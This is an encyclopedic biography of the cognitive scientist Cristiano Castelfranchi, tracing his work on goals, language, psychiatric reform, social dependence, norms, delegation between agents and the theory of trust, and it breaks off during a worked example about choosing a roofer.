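# Cristiano Castelfranchi: his career, collaborators and work on goals, agents and trust

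## Training and early research on language and psychiatry, 1969 to the early 1980s

Cristiano Castelfranchi (born in Rome on 8 June 1944) is an Italian cognitive scientist who studies what goals are, how they steer behaviour, and how one person's goals come to depend on another person's actions. He is known among researchers on artificial agents for bringing psychology and social theory into their field. He asked what a program would have to believe and want before it could sensibly be described as helping or trusting another program. In this field, an agent is a person, animal, program or robot that acts on its own goals and beliefs. A multi-agent system is a set of artificial agents that interact, compete or cooperate, such as warehouse robots that decide among themselves which one fetches which shelf.

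Castelfranchi spent most of his career at Italy's National Research Council (CNR), a public research body. He joined its Institute of Psychology in Rome (IP-CNR) in 1971 and later directed that institute's successor, the Institute of Cognitive Sciences and Technologies (ISTC-CNR), where he also founded the Goal-Oriented Agents Lab. His *Curriculum Vitae*, which stops in 2011, is the fullest record of his early years. There is little reason to doubt its dates and posts, but its remarks about influence need support from other sources because people write CVs to present themselves favorably.

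### Education and entry into the CNR

Castelfranchi graduated with honours in humanities from the University of Rome "La Sapienza" in 1969. R. Nencini (psychology) and Tullio De Mauro (philosophy of language) supervised his dissertation on the representation of meaning. He began collaborating with IP-CNR before graduating, and got a permanent research post there in 1971.

Raffaello Misiti, a physician turned psychologist, became the institute's director in March 1969. According to Silvana Misiti's admiring short biography, *Raffaello Misiti (1925-1986)* (1999), he opened the institute to biology, sociology, linguistics and artificial intelligence, and gave particular support to cognitive psychology, the study of the mind through its internal representations and processes. He also brought in social questions of the day, including disability, working conditions and psychiatric illness. Castelfranchi,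 a humanities graduate with a thesis on meaning, would have looked out of place in many psychology laboratories of the period, but at the institute he was able to work on language and mental illness at the same time.

Castelfranchi completed his training with two periods abroad. In 1973 he spent six months at the University of Vincennes (Paris VIII), studying linguistics with Nicolas Ruwet, Gilles Fauconnier and Jacques Mehler. In 1974 he spent two months at Berkeley and Stanford, studying semantics and AI in the company of George Lakoff, Herbert Clark, Terry Winograd and Roger Schank. Lakoff was a linguist who wanted to base grammar on meaning as well as syntax, and Clark was a psychologist who studied language use. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a program that obeyed typed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks, and Schank was devising ways to represent the meaning of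 a sentence independently of its wording. Programmers have to define their concepts precisely, and Castelfranchi attributes his exchanges with computer scientists to a shared taste for operational concepts over what he regarded as the ill-defined constructs of traditional psychology.

### A goal as a set-point

Castelfranchi most wanted to replace the construct of "motivation", which cognitive and social psychologists then used to explain why people do things. He found it vague and too closely tied to feeling. His alternative, the goal, drew on cybernetics, the study of control and feedback in machines and living things. He defined a goal as an anticipatory representation of a state of the world that can guide an agent's behaviour.

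A thermostat shows how this works. Suppose it is set to 20°C and the room is at 17°C. The device represents a state that does not yet exist, the room at 20°C. It compares this with the current temperature, which a sensor supplies, and switches the heating on because the room is three degrees too cold. It keeps comparing the two as the room warms, and switches the heating off when the difference reaches zero. If someone then opens a window and the reading drops to 18°C, the device switches the heating on again, although it has no representation of windows.

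Castelfranchi's *Purposiveness of Human Behavior* (2022) models goal-driven action on the TOTE unit (test, operate, test, exit) of the psychologists George Miller, Eugene Galanter and Karl Pribram. The process starts with a goal, tests it against the world, and looks for an action only if the two don't match. A reflex instead starts with a stimulus, which triggers a response. In a room at 17°C, a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heating on, while one set to 15°C does nothing, so the temperature alone cannot explain what the device does. In a conference lecture, *Goals Ontology & Dynamics in Mind & Society* (2011), Castelfranchi argues more generally that the stimulus to action is in a sense internal, because what matters is whether the goal is satisfied. This is also how he explains autonomy from the environment, since goal-driven behaviour is directed at a state that does not yet exist.

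The loop does not include feelings, and this is where it differs most from "motivation". For Castelfranchi, desires are only one kind of goal, the kind that arises within a person and is pleasant to imagine. Someone who files a tax return because the law requires it has a goal and acts on it, but may not desire to do so. Even when feelings are present, they are often not what the person is pursuing. In the 2022 paper, he argues that people who take care not to make a bad impression usually want a good reputation, rather than to avoid feeling shame.

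Castelfranchi restricts the word "goal" so that the notion, though simple, does not cover every behaviour with a useful result. If an effect of some behaviour causes that behaviour to persist, but no representation of the effect regulates it, the effect is a mere function. He also distinguishes goals from the expectations that accompany habits. A practised driver stops at a red light automatically and expects the car to slow. The light triggers the action, and the expected result strengthens the habit when it comes, but the driver never starts from a wanted state and looks for a means to it.

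Castelfranchi applies the restriction to an example from neurosis, in which an anxious person avoids company, feels relief, and so avoids company more. He thinks the relief sustains the avoidance as an expected reward attached to a conditioned routine, not because the person has unconsciously weighed the options and chosen relief as the greater advantage. This reward can override what the person would prefer to do on reflection. He offers the account as a conjecture, adding that he is not a clinical psychologist.

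The bare definition seems too broad, since it implies that a thermostat has a goal. In *More than control freaks*, Paglieri and Castelfranchi (2008) address a closely related problem in a commentary on the philosopher Susan Hurley, whose model of social cognition described goals only as parts of a self-stabilising mechanism for controlling action. They object that goals also serve to evaluate and motivate, and that intentional behaviour, deliberation and the understanding of other people's actions all require both functions. An agent can use a goal to judge an event good or bad without acting in response, and the prospect of reaching a goal can lead the agent to choose one course of action over another.

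A thermostat has one set-point, which somebody else chose, and one way to respond to a mismatch. A person who feels cold can shut the window, fetch a jumper or light the stove, and needs beliefs about which of these will work and what drawbacks each has. If the person also wants fresh air, the two goals may conflict. People also have goals they cannot pursue at all, such as Castelfranchi's example of wanting a sunny day. An agent with explicit goals can compare them, give one up, or derive a new one as a means to an old one. The cybernetic loop therefore seems best read as the minimum that something needs to count as having a goal. Most of what is interesting about human goals comes from the beliefs around them and from how they relate to one another.

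In the 2011 lecture, Castelfranchi complained that most research on cognition is "Ptolemaic" because it puts knowledge at the centre and has everything else revolve around it. He wanted a Copernican reversal that put goal-directed action at the centre, so that people acquire knowledge, reason and deal with one another for the sake of goals. In 2012, pupils and colleagues assembled a volume of essays for him with goals as its common theme.

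### Language as a hierarchy of goals

These formulations are late, but Castelfranchi's publications from the 1970s appear to support them. Many of the titles contain *scopo*, the Italian for "goal", or a word built on it, and nearly all the publications are about language. Castelfranchi wrote them with Domenico Parisi, his main collaborator on semantics (what sentences mean) and pragmatics (what speakers do with them in a given situation). They drew on generative linguistics, which describes the rules that produce the sentences of a language, and added the claim that understanding a sentence depends on explicit representations of goals and beliefs.

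If a woman says "it's cold in here" to a man sitting by an open window, the grammar of her sentence is the same whether she is complaining about the landlord or wants the window shut, so grammar alone cannot explain why she said it. If she wants the window shut, her utterance is an action that serves a chain of goals. She wants the man to believe that she finds the room cold, so that he will realise what she wants and shut the window, which will warm the room. Only the warmth is something she wants for its own sake, or nearly so. The other goals are instrumental. Castelfranchi says in the lecture that the value of a means derives from the value of its end, so if a draught shuts the window before she speaks, she no longer has a reason to make the remark.

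The analysis also shows where a remark fails. If the man replies "yes, it is" and goes on eating, the remark has achieved its lowest goal but not the next one up. The woman can see that the window is still open, so, like the thermostat at 17°C, she detects a mismatch and acts again, perhaps with a plain request. Her whole plan depends on another person's willingness to act on her goal, which is a fact about social life more than about language. Castelfranchi reports that he soon came to think the notion of a goal was just as necessary for explaining social phenomena in general, and complex emotions.

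The central publication of the partnership is the book *Linguaggio, conoscenze e scopi* ("Language, knowledge and goals"), which Il Mulino published in 1980. One of its chapters, Castelfranchi and Parisi's *Il discorso come gerarchia di scopi* ("Discourse as a hierarchy of goals"), has its thesis for a title, and extends the analysis from the single remark to connected speech. On such a view what holds a conversation or a text together is that the goals of its parts serve the goals of the whole. (The publisher John Benjamins' bibliography dates the chapter to 1975, five years before the book that contains it, so either the date is a slip or an earlier version existed.)

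Parisi and Castelfranchi also applied the method to particular problems. They turned to rhetoric at a congress in Pisa in 1976, and in *La retorica come scopistica della comunicazione* (1979) they argued that goal analysis is usually a useful approach to figures of speech. For example, when a father tells his son "I've told you a thousand times", a goal analysis might focus on what he is trying to do by exaggerating, which the son misses if he objects that the number is false. In July 1979 they reached an international audience at a conference on pragmatics in Urbino, and their contribution appeared in English as *A goal analysis of some pragmatic aspects of language* (1981).

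Castelfranchi and Parisi turned to computers in a paper for a December 1978 seminar at the Accademia della Crusca, the Florentine academy of the Italian language. *Un approccio cognitivo e processuale all'anafora* (Castelfranchi and Parisi, 1981) sets out a cognitive, process-based approach to the computer treatment of anaphora, the use of words such as "it" or "she" to refer back to something already mentioned. In "Anna put the glass on the shelf and it broke", a program has to work out whether the glass or the shelf broke, because the grammar allows both. The National Library of Israel's record for *Castelfranchi, Cristiano* also cites *Psicolinguistica*, a 1976 volume on the perception, memory and learning of language.

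Researchers in the United States were moving in the same direction. In *Conversation As Planned Behavior*, Hobbs and Evans (1980) proposed treating the participants in a conversation as planners, much like those in artificial intelligence, and analysing talk through their goals, plans and beliefs. They then applied this scheme in detail to a real conversation. The similarity probably comes from a common source in AI research on planning. Castelfranchi's visit to California six years earlier is not evidence of borrowing in either direction. The Rome work seems distinctive in its range, since it applied the same notion to requests, connected discourse and rhetorical figures. Its reach was more limited. Most of it appeared in Italian, and the publisher's page for the English paper from Urbino lists only two citing works, though the count may be incomplete.

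### Psychiatry and the reform of 1978

The other half of Castelfranchi's early work concerned psychiatry, at a time when Italy still confined large numbers of patients in asylums. Franco Basaglia, who became director of the asylum at Gorizia in 1961 and of the one at Trieste in 1971, set out to open up the asylums and eventually do without them. Foot (2014), in *Franco Basaglia and the radical psychiatry movement in Italy, 1961–78*, describes him as a leading figure in the democratic psychiatry movement who played a significant role in closing institutions and in the struggle for their patients' human rights. On 13 May 1978 the Italian parliament passed Law 180, often called the Basaglia Law. According to the psychoanalysts Nicolò and Barnà, it required the asylums to close, regulated involuntary treatment and established public mental health services, and Italy became the first country to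 dismantle its psychiatric hospitals.

By his own account, one of Castelfranchi's two main interests in those years was the analysis and prevention of mental disease by "non-constrictive methods", that is, without confinement or restraint. He names Basaglia and Misiti as his collaborators and calls this work "instrumental to the legal reform" of 1978.

Part of that claim has independent support, as the link between the CNR and the reformers was fairly old. In 1967 the council sponsored a sociological study at Gorizia of the new roles that doctors, nurses and patients were taking on as the asylum opened up. In 1975 Basaglia and the medical statistician Giulio Maccacaro began research on the psychiatric institution as a "social disease", within a CNR programme on preventive medicine directed by Raffaello Misiti. Silvana Misiti describes an intense relationship between Raffaello Misiti and both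 Franco Basaglia and his wife and co-author, Franca.

Castelfranchi's own contribution is harder to establish. Nicolò and Barnà credit the struggle behind the law to Basaglia and a group of technicians, intellectuals and politicians close to him. This description could include a young researcher at Misiti's institute, but it does not name the group's members. The claim that Castelfranchi's work helped to bring about the reform therefore rests on the CV alone, and the CV may mean only that the joint enterprise was instrumental, not that his part in it was.

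Castelfranchi's most senior role in the field came after the law passed. According to his CV, he coordinated a national CNR project on the prevention of mental diseases from 1979 to 1982. During those years the regions had to build the outpatient services that the reform had promised, and Basaglia died in August 1980, early in that work. The project could therefore have contributed only to carrying out the reform.

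## From language to artificial agents, the 1980s to 2001

Castelfranchi worked intensively on computational linguistics during the 1980s, with Parisi and with the artificial intelligence researcher Oliviero Stock. His analysis of remarks such as "it's cold in here" had already raised a problem that would lead him away from the field. A program that works out that the speaker wants the window shut must still decide whether to shut it, and that decision concerns how agents interact more than it concerns language.

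Researchers in distributed artificial intelligence were approaching the same problem from the engineering side. They divided a task among several programs instead of giving it to one, and from the mid-1980s they began to treat these programs as agents with beliefs and goals of their own. Castelfranchi writes in his CV that he was drawn to this work because its notions were clear enough to program, but that he found them "naive" and too little informed by psychological and social science. A programmer could write an agent that accepted tasks on request without asking why one agent would do what another wanted.

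Munindar Singh, a computer scientist at North Carolina State University, makes a similar complaint in *Commitments in multiagent systems* (2012). He writes that designers too often assume that they will build every agent themselves and that all the agents will be cooperative and sincere.

Castelfranchi was well placed to bring the two sides together because he headed two divisions of IP-CNR, one for artificial intelligence and the modelling of cognition and interaction, the other for social psychology. His CV dates both posts to 1971–2001, the whole of his employment there, so it is unclear when he took charge of either. In 1989 he co-founded *Sistemi Intelligenti*, an Italian journal of cognitive science and artificial intelligence, and from 1994 to 1997 he took part in a European working group on modelling agents. According to a late-1990s biographical note in JASSS, a journal of social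 simulation, he also promoted the institute's Social Behavior Simulation Project and taught cognitive psychology and artificial intelligence at the University of Siena. The note calls him a pioneer of distributed AI in Italy and Europe. Contributors often write such notes themselves, so his invited lecture on social reasoning at the 1997 IJCAI, the main international conference on artificial intelligence, is better evidence of his standing.

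Castelfranchi edited *Artificial Social Systems* (1994) with Eric Werner, who had earlier published a theory of cooperating agents that treated communication and social structure together. He wrote *Cognitive and Social Action* (1995) with Rosaria Conte (1954–2016), his main collaborator on social theory. Conte had studied philosophy in Rome and worked in San Diego under the sociologist Aaron Cicourel before joining IP-CNR in 1982. In 1998 she founded a laboratory there for agent-based social simulation, in which researchers run populations of simulated agents to see what social patterns arise. Conte (1999) argued in *Artificial social intelligence* that the problems developers met with software agents often called for better social capacities, which let an agent act adaptively among others.

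### Dependence, power and influence

According to the publisher's description, reproduced on PhilArchive, *Cognitive and Social Action* studies how individual cognition and social influence together shape human action, with implications for artificial intelligence. Its argument starts from agents who have different goals and abilities and need not care about one another.

Agents who share a world affect each other's goals whether they mean to or not. If one robot stacks one block on another, it may spoil the plan of a second robot that needed the lower block clear. Conte and Castelfranchi do not count this as properly social action, because the first robot had no goal that concerned the second.

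Dependence is a more structured relation. Suppose that Carla's cellar has flooded and she has no pump, but her neighbour Bruno has one. Carla depends on Bruno for a dry cellar even if neither of them knows it, because the relation follows from what she wants and what each of them can do. Bruno has the power to drain a cellar. Because Carla needs this done, he also has power over her, since he can help or refuse. His power over her shrinks if another neighbour buys a pump, although his own abilities have not changed. Around 1990 Castelfranchi had complained in the title of an essay that social power was "a missed point" in distributed AI.

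Once Carla learns about the pump, she has a reason to influence Bruno, which means giving him a goal he did not have. Castelfranchi's *Modeling Social Action for AI Agents* (1997) distinguishes weak from strong social action. If Carla keeps quiet because she thinks Bruno is asleep, her action is weakly social, as it rests on a belief about his mind. Knocking and asking for the pump is strongly social, because she then has a goal about what he will think and do.

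If Bruno agrees to fetch a pump for Carla, he has adopted her goal. Castelfranchi (2013), in *Cognitivizing "Norms". Norm Internalization and Processing*, defines goal adoption as coming to have a goal because one believes that another agent has it. The goal lasts only as long as the belief, so if Carla tells Bruno that a plumber is on the way, he no longer has a reason to fetch the pump. Castelfranchi notes that this definition is too broad because it also covers imitation. A child who wants an ice cream because his sister wants one fits it, but is not doing anything for her. Castelfranchi therefore suggests a stricter version, in which the adopter must want the other person to obtain what she wants.

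Adoption does not require kindness. Bruno may help for Carla's sake alone, which Castelfranchi thinks is rare. He may help because she will pay him, like Adam Smith's butcher and baker, who supply dinner out of self-interest. Or the water may threaten both houses, and clearing it may take his pump and her generator. Castelfranchi calls this last case strict cooperation and separates it from exchange because the incentives differ. In an exchange it can be rational to take the money and not deliver, whereas a partner who cheats in strict cooperation leaves his own cellar flooded too. The distinction matters for the charge of naivety because it lets a designer build agents that help one another without assuming that they are benevolent.

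Researchers could also program the theory. In 1994 Jaime Sichman, Conte, Castelfranchi and Yves Demazeau published a mechanism that lets an agent reason about networks of dependence, for instance to choose whom to ask for help. Singh credits Castelfranchi and his colleagues with first articulating the importance of interdependence among agents. He was writing in a volume in Castelfranchi's honour, where some generosity is to be expected, but he also disagrees with Castelfranchi at length in the same chapter.

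### How a norm becomes a goal

Carla's request is from one person to another, whereas Conte and Castelfranchi treat a norm as a more general demand, in which an authority has a goal for every member of a class, such as all drivers. In their theory, as restated in the 2013 article, before a norm can guide a driver's behaviour she has to recognise the demand as a norm and believe that she belongs to the class it covers. She then forms a corresponding goal of her own, weighs it against her other goals, and decides whether to comply. She forms an intention only if she decides to do so. She may drop the goal along the way because it conflicts with something she wants more or with another norm she accepts, or because she finds she cannot carry it out.

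Castelfranchi explains why people who obey a norm also end up enforcing it, although nobody has appointed them. A driver who accepts the norm of stopping at red lights also adopts the goal that other drivers stop. When one of them doesn't, she is disappointed as well as surprised, and she may reproach him.

Castelfranchi rejects the view, common in economics and behaviourist psychology, that people obey norms only because of rewards and penalties. In his account, those who issue a norm ideally want people to follow it out of respect for the norm and its authority, and fear of sanctions is a second-best motive. He compares this with a pregnant woman on a bus who claims a seat as her right. If the man in the seat gets up because the bus has reached his stop, she can sit down, but he has not acknowledged her right. If he gets up out of pity, he has not acknowledged it either, and she owes him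 gratitude that she would not owe if he had given up the seat as her right.

The example shows that motives matter to the two people on the bus. It is less clear that they matter to a tax office, which might accept money paid out of fear. Part of Castelfranchi's answer is that people who hold themselves to a norm need less surveillance and commit fewer violations. He admits it is paradoxical that a society punishes people to teach them to obey for reasons other than punishment.

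### Delegation and kinds of help

Adoption describes a social exchange from the helper's side. From the mid-1990s Castelfranchi worked on the other side, delegation, with his IP-CNR colleague Rino Falcone. They presented an early version of their theory in *"On behalf of .." Theory of delegation and levels of help* (1996), at a congress of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence. Their *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998) explains why the field needed one. Researchers often defined an agent as something that carries out tasks on somebody's behalf, and they wanted agents to be autonomous, but an agent's autonomy depends on exactly what the other party has delegated to it.

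Falcone and Castelfranchi's *Levels of Delegation and Levels of Help for Agents with Adjustable Autonomy* (1999) gives their fullest account of delegation from these years. A client delegates to a contractor when the client needs or likes an action of the contractor's and includes it in its own plan. Weak delegation involves no agreement or request. For example, a woman walking down an unlit lane sees a stranger ahead with a torch and leaves her own in her bag. He may not know she is there. She wants light, believes that he can provide it and will keep doing so, prefers his light to using up her battery, and has decided not to supply any herself.

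Strong delegation, which Falcone and Castelfranchi call "strict", rests on an agreement. If the woman asks the stranger to light her way and he accepts, he has adopted her goal, and both of them know it. He is now committed to her. If he switches off the torch, she has grounds to complain, which she did not have before he agreed.

Clients also differ in how much they specify. In closed delegation the client specifies the exact action, while in open delegation the client names a result and leaves at least part of the method to the contractor. Falcone and Castelfranchi argue that open delegation is often unavoidable, because the client cannot know in advance what conditions the contractor will meet. Two agents can therefore complete a plan that neither knows in full.

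A contractor can respond to the same request in several ways. Suppose a woman in Rome asks an assistant, human or software, to book her on the 8:00 train to Milan, where she has a meeting at noon and another the next morning. The assistant gives literal help if it books only the 8:00. It gives over-help if it sees the second meeting in her diary and also books a hotel, which goes beyond the request without changing her plan. It gives critical help if the railway has cancelled the 8:00 and it books the 8:30 instead, which changes the action she requested but still gets her to Milan before noon.

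The remaining kinds of help follow from these. An assistant that books the 8:30 and the hotel combines the last two. If the assistant learns that both meetings have moved online and so books no train, it gives hyper-critical help, because it drops both the action and the result she asked for to serve an interest she had overlooked. *Delegation-based conflicts between client and contractor* (Falcone and Castelfranchi, 2000) adds sub-help, which here might mean looking up the train times and leaving her to make the booking.

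Once the railway has cancelled the 8:00 train, an assistant that can only carry out instructions can't help. A better one has to work out why the woman wanted the train, find alternatives and judge which serves her purpose, perhaps while she is asleep. Falcone and Castelfranchi therefore regard autonomy as a requirement. They expect agents to be most useful where the client lacks the local knowledge, skill or speed to do the task, and in those situations the client can't supervise every step either.

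The same abilities make an assistant less obedient and more likely to surprise the client. Falcone and Castelfranchi call the resulting clashes collaborative conflicts, because they arise from an attempt to help. The hotel room may duplicate one that the woman's company has already booked. She may know that the 8:30 is usually late, so the assistant has saved nothing. Or she may feel that it had no right to spend her money, even on a sensible hotel. Better planning or information could prevent the first two conflicts, but not the third, which concerns what she has authorized the assistant to do.

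Falcone and Castelfranchi suggest that how much clients delegate should depend on how far they trust each of the contractor's abilities, so the woman might let the assistant choose the train but not the hotel. They offer all this as a framework and did not test which kinds of help people prefer. In their *Introduction* to the 2012 volume, Paglieri, Tummolini and colleagues report that Patrick Doherty and John-Jules Meyer extended this logic of delegation to robots and demonstrated it in a working prototype for missions with several unmanned aircraft.

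### Singh on commitments

Castelfranchi and Singh argued for nearly two decades about what it means for one agent to be committed to another, as a contractor who agrees to a task is committed to the client. Researchers on planning in the 1970s had used "commitment" for a single agent's attachment to its own plan. When the field turned to groups, many tried to build commitments between agents out of the members' shared beliefs and intentions. Castelfranchi and Singh agreed that this was a mistake, because one agent's commitment to another is a social relation with its own obligations and entitlements. Singh thanks Castelfranchi for supporting the idea when AI researchers resisted it.

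Singh writes a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). For example, C(seller, buyer, payment, goods) means the seller is committed to the buyer to supply the goods if the buyer pays. Singh holds that the seller creates this commitment simply by making the offer. He reports that Castelfranchi thinks it exists only once the buyer has accepted it. Castelfranchi's work with Falcone fits this report, at least for contracts, since their definition of strict adoption requires the helped agent to know about and accept the help.

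Castelfranchi is concerned about threats. If a declaration is enough to create a commitment, a man who announces that he will break his neighbour's windows has made a commitment to the neighbour, who becomes the creditor of a plan to harm him. Requiring the neighbour's acceptance prevents this, because he would refuse. Singh replies that refusing would not stop the man from breaking the windows, and that the neighbour can ignore the commitment or release the man from it. Acceptance also does not guarantee that a commitment stays welcome. For example, the members of a society may accept their president's commitment to punish any treasurer who embezzles, and one of them may later become treasurer.

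Singh's best argument is about offers, and it seems right. A shop's offer binds the shop while the customer is deciding. If no commitment exists until the customer accepts, the theory doesn't clearly explain the shop's position in the meantime. Singh's reply on threats is less convincing, because it shows that a victim could cope with such a commitment but not why a threat should count as one.

The two also disagree about when a debtor may cancel a commitment. Singh would let debtors cancel at will and rely on the surrounding organisation to penalise them where appropriate. For example, an online marketplace might excuse a merchant who cancels and refunds an order because a tsunami has destroyed the factory, but expel one who cancels to get a higher price. Singh thinks a merchant who needed the customer's consent to cancel would no longer be autonomous.

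These points stem from a disagreement about how commitments relate to minds. According to Singh, Castelfranchi ties a commitment closely to the beliefs, goals and intentions of the parties, whereas Singh treats it as something public that others can observe. An airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats is committed to every passenger, but it cannot have the goal of boarding them all. A friend who promises a lift to the airport and then forgets has broken a commitment, even if his intentions were good. In an open marketplace, where different companies own the agents, nobody can inspect them to check what they believe.

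Castelfranchi had criticised Singh's approach as close to behaviourism. Singh rejects this because, he argues, promises and institutions are more than observable behaviour. Castelfranchi does not appear to have published an answer to the 2012 chapter. Singh's public definition seems better for deciding whether an agent has broken a promise. But it does not explain why agents make promises or why others rely on those promises, the questions that had led Castelfranchi to beliefs and goals.

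### Sartor on legal systems

On Conte and Castelfranchi's account, a norm guides people by entering their minds, first as a belief and then as a goal. Giovanni Sartor, a legal scholar at the University of Bologna and the European University Institute, raised a difficulty for this account in *Intentional compliance with normative systems* (2012). He points out that large systems of norms guide people successfully although no individual has the whole system in mind. Nobody remembers an entire tax code, for example, and people couldn't reconstruct one from shared values or from watching their neighbours, since legislators settle many of the details at their own discretion.

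Sartor's solution is a general intention to comply with the system as a whole, whatever it turns out to require. His lecture *Commitment to comply* (Sartor 2012) gives this intention a logical form that can be simplified to Int(A | Ob(A)), meaning that the agent intends to do any action A if the system makes A obligatory. Suppose John has this intention towards the law and has injured Tom. When he learns that the law obliges people to compensate those they injure, he forms the intention to compensate Tom, even if he had never heard of the rule before. A new professor makes a similar commitment when she signs a contract to follow the university's regulations, as does a program that enters an electronic marketplace and undertakes to respect its rules.

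This keeps the theory a mental one, because John still acts on an intention of his own. Sartor allows John's motives to be anything from self-interest to morality, and one example in the lecture is a shopkeeper who obeys all the rules of a mafia organisation to avoid trouble.

Parts of Castelfranchi's 2013 article bear on the problem, though he has not answered Sartor by name. The article grew out of a talk at a 2010 workshop on norm compliance in which both men were involved. In it he concedes that obedience can become routine. A practised driver stops at a red light out of habit, though she may recall the prohibition when an ambulance behind her needs to get through. This doesn't help much with the tax code, because the driver's routine only lets her follow a norm she has already learned without having to think about it.

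Castelfranchi argues that citizens often follow norms without understanding their purpose, much as a child brushes his teeth to please his mother without knowing about decay. People who obey because an authority has spoken do not need to know beforehand what it will say, which is close to Sartor's general policy. The two would probably still disagree about the shopkeeper who obeys gangsters out of fear. Sartor holds that she has a genuine intention to comply with a system of norms. Castelfranchi thinks obedience out of fear falls short of what a norm requires, and it is doubtful whether she recognises the gangsters as an authority.

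## Directing the Rome institute and the theory of trust, 2001 to 2011

In 2001 Castelfranchi left his research post at IP-CNR for a chair of general psychology at the University of Siena, and in 2002 he became director of the new ISTC-CNR. *Searching for Connections* (Bonelli, 2011), a master's thesis on the redesign of the institute's website, describes the institute as a merger of IP-CNR with an institute of phonetics and dialectology and several groups in biomedical technology, systems science and electronics. About 120 researchers worked there, on subjects from robotics to the intelligence of monkeys. Bonelli dedicated the thesis to Castelfranchi as a "smuggler" of science, presumably because he brought ideas from one discipline into another.

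Castelfranchi founded the Goal-Oriented Agents Lab (GOAL) at the institute in 2004. He became professor of economic psychology at LUISS, a university in Rome, in 2007, and of social psychology at Uninettuno, a distance-learning university, in 2008. His directorship ended in the spring of 2011. His CV, which uses citation counts from 1 April of that year, lists the post as current, and Falcone's CV lists Falcone as acting director from 9 June.

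He received honours from both artificial intelligence and psychology. The European association for artificial intelligence, ECCAI, elected him a fellow in 2003. In 2007 the University of Turin gave him an honorary doctorate in cognitive science and its Mind & Brain prize, which he shared with the psychologist Michael Tomasello. He also co-founded the Italian Association for Cognitive Science and sat on its board from 2002. He was program chair of the first AAMAS, the main conference on multi-agent systems, in Bologna in 2002, and general chair of the eighth, in Budapest in 2009.

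### What trust consists of

Castelfranchi's main work of the decade was a theory of trust, which he developed with Rino Falcone, a physicist by training. Their theory of delegation had said little about how a client decides whether to delegate. They called trust the mental counterpart of delegation, and they set out the theory most fully in *Trust Theory* (2010). Readers have often given Castelfranchi too much of the credit. According to his CV, Falcone was the first author of their much-cited 2001 chapter on social trust, but 111 of the 249 works citing it put Castelfranchi's name first.

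Suppose Elena wants a dry house this winter and is considering asking Paolo, a roofer, to mend her roof. In the theory, trust is a relation with five parts: Elena, Paolo, the task of mending the roof, her goal of a dry house, and the context, which includes the weather. If any of these changes, her trust may change too. She might trust Paolo with the roof but not with her savings. The scheme has also been used outside engineering. *Adolescents and Trust in Online Social Interactions*, a qualitative study from 2023, used it as a guide to how teenagers come to trust one another online.

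Castelfranchi and Falcone set out the core of the theory in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), ten years before the book. They described the beliefs that make up Elena's trust. She has to believe that Paolo can mend the roof and that he will. Because Paolo makes his own decisions, believing that he will do it depends on believing that he intends to and that he won't change his mind halfway through. She should also believe that he is confident he can do it, since it is hard to trust someone who doubts himself.

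Elena also believes that she needs Paolo, or at least that she will do better by relying on him than by managing without him. She expects that the roof will be mended, too, but she could expect this without trusting Paolo, for example if she assumes that somebody will mend it.

Even with all this in place, the roof may still leak, because it may rain for a month. Castelfranchi and Falcone therefore separate internal trust, which concerns Paolo's ability and willingness, from external trust, which concerns opportunities, resources and obstacles. Each can partly make up for a lack of the other. If Elena has a solid contract and a reliable court to enforce it, she needs less trust in Paolo himself. But they deny that the contract replaces trust, because she is then trusting the contract and the court.

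Only someone with goals and beliefs can trust, but they can trust things that have neither. In *Trust*, a later handbook chapter, Castelfranchi and Falcone (2020) argue that people can trust instruments and technologies as well as other people. A climber's trust in a rope would then rest on beliefs about its strength and condition, not about any intentions.

### From belief to action

The theory uses "trust" for three things that ordinary speech often doesn't distinguish: an attitude, a decision and an act. Elena's good opinion of Paolo is an attitude, which can be stronger or weaker. She may hold it for years without hiring him because her roof is sound. When the roof starts to leak, she may make the yes-or-no decision to rely on him, and then she acts on it by giving him the keys and a deposit.

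To get from one to the other, Castelfranchi and Falcone calculate a degree of trust from the strength of Elena's beliefs:

degree of trust = opportunity × ability × willingness

Each term measures how strongly she believes that Paolo has the opportunity to do the job, has the ability, or is willing. The willingness term is the product of her belief that he intends to do the job and her belief that he will persist. If she is 90% sure of opportunity, ability, intention and persistence, her degree of trust is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.66, so she still expects about a one in three chance of a leaking roof.

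Multiplying the beliefs is correct only if they are independent, which Castelfranchi and Falcone explicitly assume. This assumption is often false. Suppose Elena thinks Paolo is equally likely to be a good craftsman, who is both able and willing, or a fraud, who is neither. Her beliefs in his ability and his willingness are then 0.5 each, and their product is 0.25. But she should put the chance of a mended roof at 0.5, since the good craftsman would mend it and the fraud would not. The assumption also fits badly with their own point that someone who trusts Paolo's abilities will expect him to notice and overcome obstacles.

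In 2003 Castelfranchi, Falcone and Giovanni Pezzulo, a colleague in Rome, published a model that combined the factors in a different way. It used fuzzy cognitive maps, diagrams in which factors strengthen or weaken one another through weighted links. Such maps can in principle represent connections that simple multiplication ignores. *Building Robust Crowdsourcing Systems with Reputation-aware Decision Support Techniques* (2015) places the model among those meant for cases where an agent has too little past evidence.

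Even when Elena's trust is high, she has to accept some risk to decide to rely on someone. Suppose a cheaper roofer would save her €5,000, but he works with an open flame and there is a 1% chance that he will burn down her uninsured house, which is worth €300,000. The expected loss is €3,000, so on average she would gain €2,000. She may refuse anyway, because she won't risk losing the house at any odds. Castelfranchi and Falcone include this in the model as a threshold of acceptable damage, and they think well-designed artificial agents should have one too.

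The model also separates different ways of trusting too much. Elena may overrate Paolo because she has never checked his work, or she may judge him correctly and still risk too much when he is unlikely to succeed. Someone who asks for a fifth reference after four good ones makes a different mistake, because the extra evidence isn't worth the effort of getting it. A client who trusts too little misses good contractors, and wastes time on checks and on instructions so detailed that the contractor can't use his own skill.

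### Is trust more than a probability?

Castelfranchi and Falcone wrote the 2000 paper against the view, common in economics and game theory, that trust is just a probability. The sociologist Diego Gambetta had described trusting someone as judging it probable enough that they will do something beneficial, or at least harmless. The economist Oliver Williamson concluded from views like this that if trust in business is only a calculation of risk, the word adds nothing, and economists should keep it for family, friends and lovers. Castelfranchi and Falcone agreed that this would follow if trust were just a probability, so they had to show that it was something more.

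They argue that equal probabilities can call for different remedies. Suppose Elena is choosing between two roofers and sees no outside obstacles, so she puts opportunity at 1. Paolo is skilled but has little interest in a small job, so she puts his ability at 0.9 and his willingness at 0.5. Luca is an eager beginner, with ability 0.5 and willingness 0.9. The product is 0.45 for both.

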